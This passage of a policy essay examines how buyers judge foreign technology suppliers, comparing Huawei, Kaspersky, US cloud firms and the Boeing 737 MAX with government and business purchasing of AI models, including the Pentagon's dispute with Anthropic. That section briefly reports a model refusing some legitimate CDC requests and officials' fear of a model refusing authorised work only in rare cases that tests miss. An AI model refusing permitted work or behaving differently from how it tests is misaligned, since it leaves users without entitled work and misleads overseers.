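British operators kept buying Huawei equipment. In January 2020, after two damning reports in a row, the NCSC (2020) advised them to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to limit it to 35% of the rest of their 5G and new fibre networks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, other European governments reasoned that if America's closest intelligence partner thought it could manage Huawei, perhaps they could find a compromise too.

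Huawei kept its place in the British market despite hundreds of published faults, and the inspections that found them gave officials a reason to let it stay. This is good evidence for the governance view, although price must have helped. Operators that already had a lot of Huawei equipment also had a strong reason to prefer a policy that let them keep it.

### Why Britain changed its mind

On July 14, 2020, less than six months later, the government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The faults alone can't explain the reversal, because officials already knew about them in January.

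The official explanation is American sanctions. In May the US had barred companies worldwide from using American technology to make Huawei-designed chips. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to either redesign its products around other companies' processors or build chips without American tools, a job it thought would normally take decades. Either way, the Banbury engineers would face unfamiliar products, and in the second case unfamiliar tools too. The sanctions also appeared to stop Huawei from sending affected equipment and designs to the centre, because the centre belonged to a company on the American blacklist.

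Huawei's poor engineering made the sanctions more damaging. Fitting new processors into old designs is risky, and after its experience with Huawei, the NCSC had no confidence that the company could do it safely. A company with a better record might have got more time.

Politics also played a part. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled against the decision to let Huawei stay. The day after the ban, Reuters' *Trump on UK's Huawei ban* (2020) quoted President Trump taking credit for persuading other countries: "I did this myself for the most part". Britain denied that he alone was responsible. But the Observer, in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2020), reported that officials had privately told Huawei the reasons were partly "geopolitical" and had given the company the impression that Britain might reconsider if Trump lost the election.

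Britain kept its ban on Huawei after Trump lost the 2020 election. In 2022 it made the ban legally binding through notices to 35 operators, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). This weakens the theory that Britain acted only to please Trump, but not the theory that it acted to please Washington, because the US sanctions on Huawei outlasted his presidency.

The NCSC's argument is technically sound, but the US sanctions provided no new information about Huawei's equipment. They made it impractical for Britain to keep checking the equipment, and Britain's trust had depended on those checks. The board's 2021 report describes how Huawei moved the evaluation centre into a separate company so that it could continue, but Huawei had already lost its British 5G business by then.

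The NCSC gave five reasons for treating Huawei as a high-risk supplier: its large share of the British market, China's intelligence law, Chinese cyberattacks on Britain, Huawei's poor engineering and opaque processes, and the sanctions. Huawei could have done little about any of these except its engineering and opaque processes.

Removing the equipment has been slow and expensive. BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, expected to spend £500 million and reportedly missed an earlier deadline for removing it from the core of its network, according to TechRadar's *BT reportedly misses deadline to ditch Huawei kit*. In Canada, Legree (2026) reports in *Bell, Telus unclear on timeline for removing Huawei equipment* that two of the largest operators won't commit to the government's original deadline.

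The European Union is considering a law that would give operators three years to remove equipment from suppliers it considers high-risk. Huang (2026), in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official*, reports an industry estimate that removal would cost €30 billion to €40 billion, compared with the European Commission's estimate of roughly €10 billion to €13 billion. Much of the gap arises because the Commission counted only mobile networks. Operators commissioned the higher estimate and oppose the law, but they had also used the equipment for years and were evidently content to keep it, while the distrust came mainly from governments.

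### Kaspersky's Swiss servers

In September 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software. A month later the company announced a Global Transparency Initiative. In 2018 it opened a centre in Zurich, later followed by others, where officials and business customers could read its source code and examine its updates. It also moved the processing of many customers' data from Russia to Switzerland and paid for outside audits.

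Nobody is publicly known to have found a back door at one of these centres. This is weak evidence that none existed, because visitors rarely publish what they see and a short visit can't cover much code. Banbury had about 40 specialists for a decade, and they still had trouble confirming what they were reading.

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software nationwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) assesses the risk of the company's products by "whether they can be used strategically to cause harm", rather than by how well they work. Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the security services, and the company didn't dispute this. Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer. Officials feared that Russia could use that access to copy files or install malware, or could withhold updates from chosen customers and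 leave them exposed. The published text bases its case on what Russia could do and gives no example of Kaspersky having done it.

The department knew that Kaspersky processed North American customers' data on Swiss servers, but this didn't help the company because staff in Russia could still access its systems. Who can log in to a server, and which government can give that person orders, matters more to a worried buyer than where the server is.

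Inspecting the code in Zurich also could not show officials which patterns the software would look for later. Antivirus software looks for suspicious patterns and sends matching files to the company for analysis. The department noted that Kaspersky could change these patterns daily and use them to search for sensitive files.

In 2017 Kaspersky acknowledged that some years earlier its software had uploaded secret NSA hacking tools from an American's home computer. The company said that the software had correctly identified the tools as malware and that it had deleted its copy. If so, the product worked as intended, and reviewers would have found no fault in its code.

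Kaspersky made a last offer before the ban. Its *A shield of trust* describes a framework for checking the company's products throughout their life, with measures that included keeping American data in the United States. Kaspersky complained that the department "simply ignored" the proposal, according to TechRadar's *Kaspersky offered third-party review of code before ban from US markets*. The complaint seems unfair, since the determination describes meetings, follow-up questions and reasons for rejecting the company's proposals, though the details are in a confidential appendix.

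Kaspersky (2024) raised a stronger objection, arguing that the decision rested on the geopolitical climate and "theoretical concerns" rather than a thorough evaluation of its products. The department rejected the proposed technical safeguards partly because none was "completely effective", a standard that no security measure meets. Britain, by contrast, had accepted limited assurance from Huawei for years. American officials evidently wanted a risk close to zero, which is easier to insist on when customers can switch to any of a dozen other antivirus products.

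Germany's experience makes the role of the state clearer. In March 2022, about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the German cybersecurity agency warned against using Kaspersky software. The Zurich centre had been open for more than three years. The agency didn't claim to have found a new flaw in the software, but its view of what Russia might do had changed.

The ban closed a market that had provided just under 10% of Kaspersky's 2023 revenue. The company's departure also illustrated the officials' argument. In September 2024 its software replaced itself with another company's antivirus on many Americans' computers. Kaspersky had announced a handover and made the switch to keep its customers protected, but many were startled to find a program they hadn't installed.

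### American cloud companies after Snowden

After Edward Snowden's leaks of June 2013, most foreign customers of the companies named in them worried about the NSA, not the companies' products. Kerry, then running the Commerce Department, recalls annoying people at the White House by stressing the commercial damage in discussions that had dealt only with national security.

In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that damage at $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. The lower figure was based on American companies losing about 10% of the foreign cloud market to competitors, and the higher one on their losing 20%. The 10% came partly from a survey in which a tenth of foreign respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. The research company Forrester suggested that the loss could reach $180 billion,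 but in 2015 it cut its estimate to about $47 billion.

Some companies visibly lost business. The German government ended a contract with Verizon in 2014 and said the surveillance was the reason. The network equipment maker Cisco reported in late 2013 that orders had fallen by 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia, although it mostly blamed weak economies.

Overall, American cloud companies kept growing after Snowden's disclosures. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $4.6 billion in 2014 to $7.9 billion in 2015. Synergy Research Group found that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, mainly because American companies grew faster. American companies might have grown even more without the disclosures, so these figures don't rule out lost sales, but they make the larger estimates of their losses hard to believe.

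The companies mainly offered customers more information. Under a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2014, they could publish the number of secret intelligence orders they received, in bands of 1,000. Microsoft reported fewer than 1,000 orders for customers' content in the first half of 2013, affecting between 15,000 and 15,999 accounts out of several hundred million. These figures reassured customers about mass surveillance, but a ministry in Berlin still couldn't tell whether its own accounts were among those affected. Microsoft also opened centres near Seattle and in Brussels where governments could read its source code, much as Kaspersky later did, but source code reveals little about secret orders.

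The US government also changed some of its rules. A 2014 presidential directive extended some privacy protections to foreigners, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records.

European judges were not satisfied. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had complained about Facebook sending his data to the United States. In October 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which thousands of companies transferred such data. It objected that American law allowed the authorities general access to people's communications and gave Europeans no way to challenge this in court. The court struck down Safe Harbour's successor, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. It found that the 2014 directive gave Europeans no rights they could enforce against American agencies, and that the ombudsperson Privacy Shield had created to handle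 complaints couldn't give the intelligence services binding orders.

Washington had offered policies and published numbers, but the court wanted enforceable rights. In 2022, the United States created a special court to review Europeans' complaints. A lower European court upheld the resulting arrangement in 2025, but an appeal is pending.

Through all of this, customers mostly kept sending their data, usually under standard contracts that the rulings left standing. Some could pay for stronger protection. From 2016 Microsoft sold a German version of its cloud in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlled access to the data, so Microsoft couldn't hand it over by itself. In 2018 Microsoft stopped taking new customers for it, saying that customers' needs had shifted and the service's isolation limited what it could offer. German buyers were among the angriest about the NSA, but too few would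 give up features for protection from it.

Kerry points out that the power of social media platforms also added to the distrust. But people who distrusted American technology mostly kept buying it, as we would expect on the capability view.

### How one country's approval of an aircraft travels

An airline in Kenya can buy a Boeing without anyone in Kenya studying Boeing's drawings. The regulator in the manufacturer's country, which for Boeing is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examines the design and issues a type certificate. A foreign regulator then validates the certificate. It usually concentrates on new features and points where its own rules differ, and accepts the FAA's findings on everything else. Under a US-EU agreement in force since 2011, each side accepts many of the other's minor approvals without technical review.

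Countries can accept each other's aircraft certificates because an international body sets minimum standards and the larger regulators keep checking each other's competence. When an aircraft crashes, the country where it happened investigates and publishes a report, so a regulator that approves unsafe designs will eventually embarrass itself. Europe and the United States also sell aircraft to each other, and either could retaliate if the other rejected its certificates unfairly.

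The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorizes some of Boeing's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. A foreign regulator that trusted the FAA was therefore also trusting Boeing to check parts of its own design.

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitched too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move part of the tail at once from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and extended its use to low-speed flight. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had concealed the extension to low-speed flight from the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots needed. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia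 in March 2019, and 346 people died.

The FAA had certified an aircraft without properly understanding one of its most dangerous systems. The FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reached much the same conclusion in a joint review in October 2019.

Foreign regulators had stopped waiting for the FAA by then. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash and the European Union the day after that, while the FAA still maintained that the plane was safe. The FAA grounded it on March 13. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France for analysis rather than to the United States. The European regulator then refused to rely on the FAA to approve Boeing's changes and carried out its own wider review of the design. It let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. Chinese airlines didn't resume MAX flights until 2023.

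Even so, regulators still validate each other's certificates, though the Europeans now examine critical systems on new Boeing aircraft more closely. Airlines were more forgiving. In June 2019, with the MAX still grounded worldwide, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. It presumably got a good price, and Airbus, the only real alternative, had a waiting list of several years. It could also rely on regulators to keep the aircraft grounded until it was fixed.

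### Faults, independence and the state

| Case | Did inspection find real faults? | Was the inspector independent? | What did buyers distrust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei in Britain | Yes, hundreds | Largely: Huawei paid, officials directed | The engineering and the Chinese state |
| Kaspersky | None made public | Visitors were, but they saw what Kaspersky showed them | The Russian state |
| American cloud companies | Not in the products; courts found fault with the law | The European court was | The American state |
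| Boeing 737 MAX | Too late; investigators found them after the crashes | Partly: Boeing's staff did some of the FAA's work | The aircraft, then the FAA |

Published faults did little harm to exporters' sales. Huawei kept its British customers through years of highly critical inspection reports, while Kaspersky lost its American customers with no published fault in its products. Buyers who know what is wrong with a product can plan around it. This record should reassure AI developers that are nervous about letting evaluators publish bad results.

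An inspector's independence matters a good deal when the doubt is about the product. The FAA's approval lost much of its value abroad once people learned how little the agency had checked for itself. Independence did not help Kaspersky, because the doubt was about what the Russian government might do in the future, and no inspector can promise that.

These four famous cases can't separate three possible explanations for the results. One is that inspection can resolve distrust of a product but not of a state, though American cloud companies don't fit this neatly, since they kept their customers without ever resolving the complaint about their government. The availability of substitutes may explain the results just as well. Britain could turn to Nokia and Ericsson for 5G equipment, and antivirus software was easy to replace, but nobody in Europe offered a cloud service as good as Amazon's.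 Relations between the countries also matter, because most of the American companies' angry customers lived in allied countries.

### Where AI differs

AI models change much faster than any of these products except Kaspersky's detection patterns. Boeing spent about five years getting the MAX certified, and it needs approval for later design changes. The Banbury centre aimed to examine each product at least once every two years. DeepSeek released ten versions under one model name in nineteen months. At that pace, one inspection every two years would cover about one release in twelve.

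Inspectors also learn less from an AI model's weights than from source code. A Banbury engineer could point to the lines that caused a fault and check whether Huawei had rewritten them. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a model, even with the deepest audit access. Regulators also have nothing for AI comparable to aviation's agreed idea of what makes an aircraft fit to fly.

AI models should be easier to inspect than Huawei's equipment in one respect, because countries could share test results more easily. Four British operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so the centre had to repeat much of its work. It also couldn't benefit from inspections abroad, because Huawei never proved that other countries used the same code. An AI developer can serve the same weights worldwide and publish a fingerprint of the file. If regulators could confirm that fingerprint on the server,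 and the developer used the same hidden instructions and filters everywhere, a British test result would also be useful in Kenya. But Kenya would have to trust the British testers. It also has no frontier model to offer for inspection in return, so it would lack the leverage that keeps European and American aircraft regulators honest with each other.

The largest difference is how long users have to adjust when trust is lost. Britain gave its operators more than seven years to replace Huawei's 5G equipment, which kept working in the meantime. Kaspersky's American customers had about three months before their updates stopped. Foreign users of Fable 5 had no warning of the June 2026 cut-off and lost access immediately, because a hosted model stops working as soon as the developer switches it off.

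## How governments decide which models to use

A government department usually needs three approvals before its staff can use a closed model. Security officials have to accept the service, buyers need a lawful way to pay for it, and someone has to approve the task it will be used for. A developer's safety framework plays a small part in most of these decisions.

### The American route

An American agency starts with the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves cloud services for government use. The developer picks a level (Low, Moderate or High) based on how much harm a breach would do. Higher levels require more safeguards, including rules on who can log in, how the company encrypts data and how quickly it fixes flaws. Under the traditional process, an accredited outside assessor tests those safeguards. Other agencies can then reuse the results, but an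 official at each one must still accept the remaining risk and sign an authorisation.

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs FedRAMP and much of the government's purchasing. A developer used to need an agency to sponsor it before it could begin the FedRAMP process, but a new version, FedRAMP 20x, removes that requirement, according to GSA's *AI in action* (2025). In August 2025, GSA began prioritizing AI chat services that agencies wanted, that were on its list of pre-negotiated contracts, and that could meet the 20x requirements within two months (GSA, 2025).

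OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service to qualify. FedRAMP's reasons were that the product had the features large organisations need, OpenAI guaranteed to keep customers' data separate, more than five major agencies wanted it, and they could buy it through GSA. None of these reasons concerns whether the model deceives people or helps criminals. OpenAI planned to finish the Low level by early November, but at the end of December GSA expected the first three AI approvals in January. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had reached the Moderate level.

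Price was little obstacle for federal agencies, since OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's access for a dollar in August 2025. Both companies presumably expected agencies to come to depend on their products, much as the capability view predicts.

The White House budget office also sets rules specific to AI. Its April 2025 purchasing memo tells agencies to avoid contracts that lock them in to one supplier, and to stop suppliers from training public models on the government's private data without consent. A companion memo covers "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who gets a benefit. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them and keep a person in charge. An outside evaluation could help, but it can't replace testing the system on the agency's own task.

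A third memo, from December 2025, does require safety documents, but its purpose is to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires language models to be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must obtain an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card from the supplier. A system card therefore helps a developer qualify for a federal contract. But every serious supplier can produce one, so the requirement probably does more to exclude developers that publish nothing than to reward careful ones.

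### Britain, the European Union and Japan

In Britain, which has no central list like FedRAMP's, each department decides for itself which cloud services to use. Suppliers can sell these services through a purchasing framework called G-Cloud, where they describe how they meet the National Cyber Security Centre's 14 cloud security principles, including one on where the data is and whose law applies to it. A department can send ordinary government data abroad if it accepts the risk, and it must assess the effect on privacy when processing personal data is likely to be high-risk.

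Central departments must also publish a record of any algorithmic tool that strongly influences decisions about people or interacts directly with the public. The developer only has to give the department enough information to complete it. The Procurement Act 2023 allows ministers to bar a supplier on national security grounds, however well its products perform.

Britain's AI Security Institute also has some of the best government testers in the world. But the institute said when it was founded that it would not designate any system as safe, so a department can't treat its tests as a certificate. The tests may still influence officials informally, and a supplier that the institute had publicly criticised would have to explain the criticism to them.

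The European Union has common purchasing and privacy laws, but its members run their own security schemes. France has the strictest well-known one, SecNumCloud, which the state requires for much of its especially sensitive data. The provider must keep the data in the EU and have its headquarters there. No single non-European shareholder may own more than 24% of the provider, and non-European shareholders together may own no more than 39%. OpenAI or Google could not qualify alone, regardless of what they published about safety. S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology but is controlled by the French defence group Thales, qualified in December 2025. Where SecNumCloud is required, the French state can use a closed model only if the developer lets a qualified provider host it.

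The European Commission published a scoring system for its own cloud purchases in October 2025. Supply chain counts for 20% of the score, while security and compliance together count for 10%. Most of the points outside security and compliance depend on who controls the service and the technology behind it.

The EU's AI Act regulates how public bodies use models in sensitive areas such as welfare and policing. Public bodies will have to assess the effect on people's rights before they use many high-risk systems, though the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules. The Commission has published model contract clauses that buyers can use to demand risk management, documentation and audits. Safety evidence can count under these clauses, but buyers don't have to use them, and no EU rule requires companies to sign the Code of Practice to make a sale.

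Japan comes closest to asking about a developer's governance. Ministries normally buy cloud services from a list called ISMAP, and services need a security audit to be listed. In May 2025 the Digital Agency added a guideline for generative AI. Under it, each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, officials use a checklist when choosing a supplier, and an expert board advises on high-risk projects. The checklist covers how the supplier manages AI and controls harmful output, so a supplier could use a safety framework or an outside test to support its answers.

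India puts more weight on where data is stored. Its electronics ministry approves cloud providers for government work only if they keep the data in India and pass an audit.

| Requirement | Main concern | Would a safety framework or outside model test count? |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP (US) | Security | No; the outside assessment covers the cloud service |
| Budget office purchasing rules (US) | Lock-in, data use and political neutrality | A system card can meet one requirement |
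| High-impact use rules (US) | The model's behaviour in that use | It can support the agency's own tests |
| Cloud security principles (UK) | Security and data location | Not formally |
| SecNumCloud (France) | Security, data location and foreign control | No |
| High-risk use rules (EU) | Safety and people's rights | It can support the required assessments |
| ISMAP (Japan) | Security | No |
| Generative AI guideline (Japan) | The model's safety and the supplier's governance | Yes, as supporting evidence |

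Governments have good reason to concentrate on security, because auditors have decades of experience with passwords and encryption and can say fairly definitely whether a company meets a standard. Nobody has an equally settled test for whether a model is honest. But continuity of access hardly appears in the table. The American rules against lock-in help an agency leave a supplier, and SecNumCloud limits foreign control of the host, but neither guarantees that a model will stay available.

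### What governments ask for instead

Governments therefore try to include the missing protection in their agreements. The Stanford memo describes legal arrangements to keep data in the country and assure access to foreign models, combined with domestic capacity in case that access fails. According to IFP, most countries want "American technology, but not American dependency".

Governments most often ask for hosting on their own territory. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to let British customers store their data in the UK, as the Ministry of Justice was buying ChatGPT for its staff. Local storage satisfies laws about where data may go and makes the local regulator's job easier. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can still order an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the server is. In June 2025, French senators asked Microsoft's legal director in France to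 guarantee under oath that this would never happen to French citizens' data, and he said he couldn't.

Local hosting doesn't prevent a government from losing access to a model either. The June order against Anthropic restricted access based on users' nationality, so moving the server from Virginia to London would not have restored a British official's access to Fable 5.

A local operator gives more protection, because the American company's staff no longer control the machines. S3NS works this way in France. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a similar service for Germany's public sector, on a cloud run by SAP's subsidiary Delos. The operator can refuse an informal request from abroad and may be able to keep the service running for a while during a dispute. But it still needs software updates, new chips and permission to use the model. An American order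 could stop all three, and the local copy would slowly become obsolete.

IFP also suggests confidential computing for governments that worry about privacy. If the hardware works as advertised, this could stop a cloud company from reading a ministry's files, but it doesn't give the ministry any control over the next version of the model.

Some governments want promises in the contract. In April 2025 Microsoft pledged to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to make that pledge binding in its contracts with European governments. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if it lost in court. A customer can sue if Microsoft doesn't fight, so this is much better than a statement of good intentions. But litigation takes months, and Anthropic had to switch its models off the same evening.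 Compensation may not help much if the contract only refunds fees, since a customer that pays $50 a month and loses $1,000 in interrupted work would get $50 back.

Using several suppliers protects against one company's outage, price rise or bankruptcy, but less against a government order that affects several of them at once. Suppose a ministry uses two American models, and each has a 2% chance of becoming unavailable in a given month. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But if half of each model's risk comes from an order that would affect both companies, the chance of losing both is about 1%, which is 25 times higher. A second supplier based in another country would therefore reduce the risk more than a third American one.

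CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) advises the US government to encourage exporters to use common technical standards, so that buyers can upgrade or change vendors. I suspect American exporters have mixed feelings about this. IFP lists as an advantage of cloud exports that recurring subscriptions tie commercial success to long-term dependence on American infrastructure, but buyers are trying to avoid that dependence.

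An open-weight fallback is the only one of these protections that keeps working if every foreign supplier withdraws. It needs hardware, staff who can run it and regular practice at switching over. Stanford found that many sovereign AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. An untested fallback may fail when it is needed, and even a tested one won't match the frontier model on the hardest work. Governments could start by deciding which jobs only need a "good enough" model, which Stanford says many have yet to do.

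Smaller countries might also buy together. Stanford describes a possible "third stack" of open-weight models and varied hardware, which would work only if a group of middle powers agreed on standards and pooled their purchases. That would be difficult, and Washington might try to break up the group by offering some members separate deals.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, it already had most of the protections a foreign ministry could ask for. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that defence officials had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It also recounted that Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation and two Pentagon equivalents in June 2025, and that Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth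 up to $200 million in July.

The military used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude. Once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it, without Anthropic's supervision. The contract allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits.

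In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted to.

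Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic on February 24 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the military. He gave the company until February 27 to drop its limits on the military's use of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The company was formally designated a supply chain risk in early March.

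Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote the memo that justified it. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases. He also said Anthropic had wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a red line.

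The government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it distrusted the company. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, argued that a company embedded in military systems can't expect to reserve "a private veto over lawful operations".

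This is a serious argument, because the Pentagon would need new models from Anthropic every few months. Tests would catch a model that always refused to pick a target but could easily miss one that refused only in rare circumstances. Safeguards have also disrupted government work by accident. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 in June 2026 made the Pentagon's fear seem more plausible, though they came after the designation and affected a different product.

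Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, didn't believe the fear was genuine. The Pentagon had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat. On March 4, after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and that the designation violated the law under which it was made. She added that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

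Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The government won that case on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). According to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), this court attributed the dispute to the contract terms Anthropic had refused, not to its speech.

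The two courts applied different laws, but they also required different amounts of evidence. Lin wanted some evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The two judges in the majority accepted a reasonable fear about a product nobody can fully inspect. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao had said at the hearing, "This is a fundamental black box." Under the majority's standard, the government could exclude any closed model whose maker it distrusted, since every frontier model is a black box. I think Lin was right about sabotage, because the government produced almost no evidence for it. The majority's concern about future refusals is more reasonable, though declining to renew the contract would have dealt with much of it.

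Both rulings stood in November. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). After the California ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

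Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on September 11 that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models, roughly seven months after its break with Anthropic. The Pentagon is one of the richest customers in the world, and it had alternatives available while the old model was still running. A foreign ministry that lost a deeply embedded model overnight would be in a far worse position.

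Foreign governments could read the dispute in two ways. Anthropic gave up a $200 million agreement and risked much more to keep two promises, which makes its other promises more believable. This might reassure a health ministry that worries about American pressure on its supplier, although the surveillance limit protected only Americans and the same contract permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence. A foreign defence ministry might also conclude, as Hegseth did, that a supplier with firm principles could one day apply them to its customer's operations. Anthropic can't remove that worry by publishing its principles more clearly, because the ministry is worried about the principles themselves.

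### What voters think of the regulators

Elected governments also have to defend their choice of supplier in public. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 outside the United States, whom they trusted to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China.

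Nine of the 25 countries are in the EU, which may have raised the EU's score. But the United States scored almost as low at home as abroad, with 44% of Americans trusting their government to regulate AI and 47% not trusting it. In India, 89% trusted their government, which probably gives an Indian minister more freedom than most to approve a foreign model.

These answers are about governments, and few respondents are likely to have known much about any country's AI rules. Many were probably giving their general opinion of the United States or China. Pew asked before the June 2026 cut-off, so the American figure could be lower now. A German minister who proposes sending citizens' tax records to an American AI company still starts with a sceptical audience, and one who proposes a Chinese company would usually face more scepticism.

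It is much less clear that public distrust changes which model a government uses. Germany's public sector is getting OpenAI's models through a German operator, and Britain's Ministry of Justice bought ChatGPT with data storage in Britain. In both cases the government kept the American model and changed who runs it or where its data is stored. A minister can explain a local server to voters more easily than a system card.

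## How businesses choose between models

Companies buying AI don't have to defend their choices to voters, and they can usually sign contracts much faster than ministries. There is also more evidence of how companies choose, because investors survey executives, and payment companies and marketplaces record what businesses buy. Trust looks much more important in the surveys than in the purchase records.

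### What executives say

In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures asked companies why they had moved to a new model. Of the respondents, 46% named security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities (quoted in Willison, 2024). These figures add up to far more than 100%, so respondents could evidently pick several reasons, and the narrow lead for security and safety doesn't show that it decided more purchases than price did. The category also combines two worries, so a manager afraid of data leaks would give the same answer as one afraid that the model will deceive customers. Menlo linked Anthropic's gains that year to performance, since some companies left OpenAI's GPT-4 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the best model available.

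Wang, Kahl and Xu of the venture capital firm a16z asked more directly about trust in a survey of 100 senior executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million (*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, 2026). About 80% were comfortable getting models directly from the developer instead of through a cloud company, up from about 40% in March 2024. Over a third preferred closed models, citing how fast the models improve, a shortage of AI staff and, to the surprise of Wang and colleagues, data security. A company with few engineers may reasonably think that OpenAI will protect a server better than it could, even though an open-weight model would let it keep data in-house.

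In the same survey, 65% said they preferred to buy AI from established software suppliers when they could, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. An executive who trusts Microsoft after using its products for twenty years is relying on experience that a safety framework cannot provide.

Menlo and a16z each found that a company they had invested in led business spending on models. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 495 American decision-makers for Menlo, estimated that Anthropic, in which Menlo has a stake, received 40% of this spending and OpenAI 27%. The a16z survey gave OpenAI, in which a16z has a stake, about 56%. Both estimates could be roughly right, because Menlo included startups, while a16z surveyed only large companies and so left out the coding startups that buy a lot from Anthropic. But neither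 report gives the wording of its questions, and neither surveyed a random sample of businesses, so small differences between their percentages mean little.

*AI sovereignty*, a paper by Gao Zhenyu, Jiang Wenxi and three colleagues, examines more than 28,000 exchanges between listed Chinese firms and investors from January 2022 to June 2025. Investors often asked which AI models a firm used. According to CUHK Business School's description of the paper, *When data security drives AI preference*, many firms hesitated to adopt AI until DeepSeek's models became popular in early 2025, and then adopted it quickly.

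The researchers concluded that price wasn't the reason, even though DeepSeek was much cheaper than ChatGPT. The firms that avoided foreign models and welcomed domestic ones often used data-related terms in their annual reports, which suggests their data was especially valuable to them. Firms that used foreign models limited them to low-risk work such as translation and customer service.

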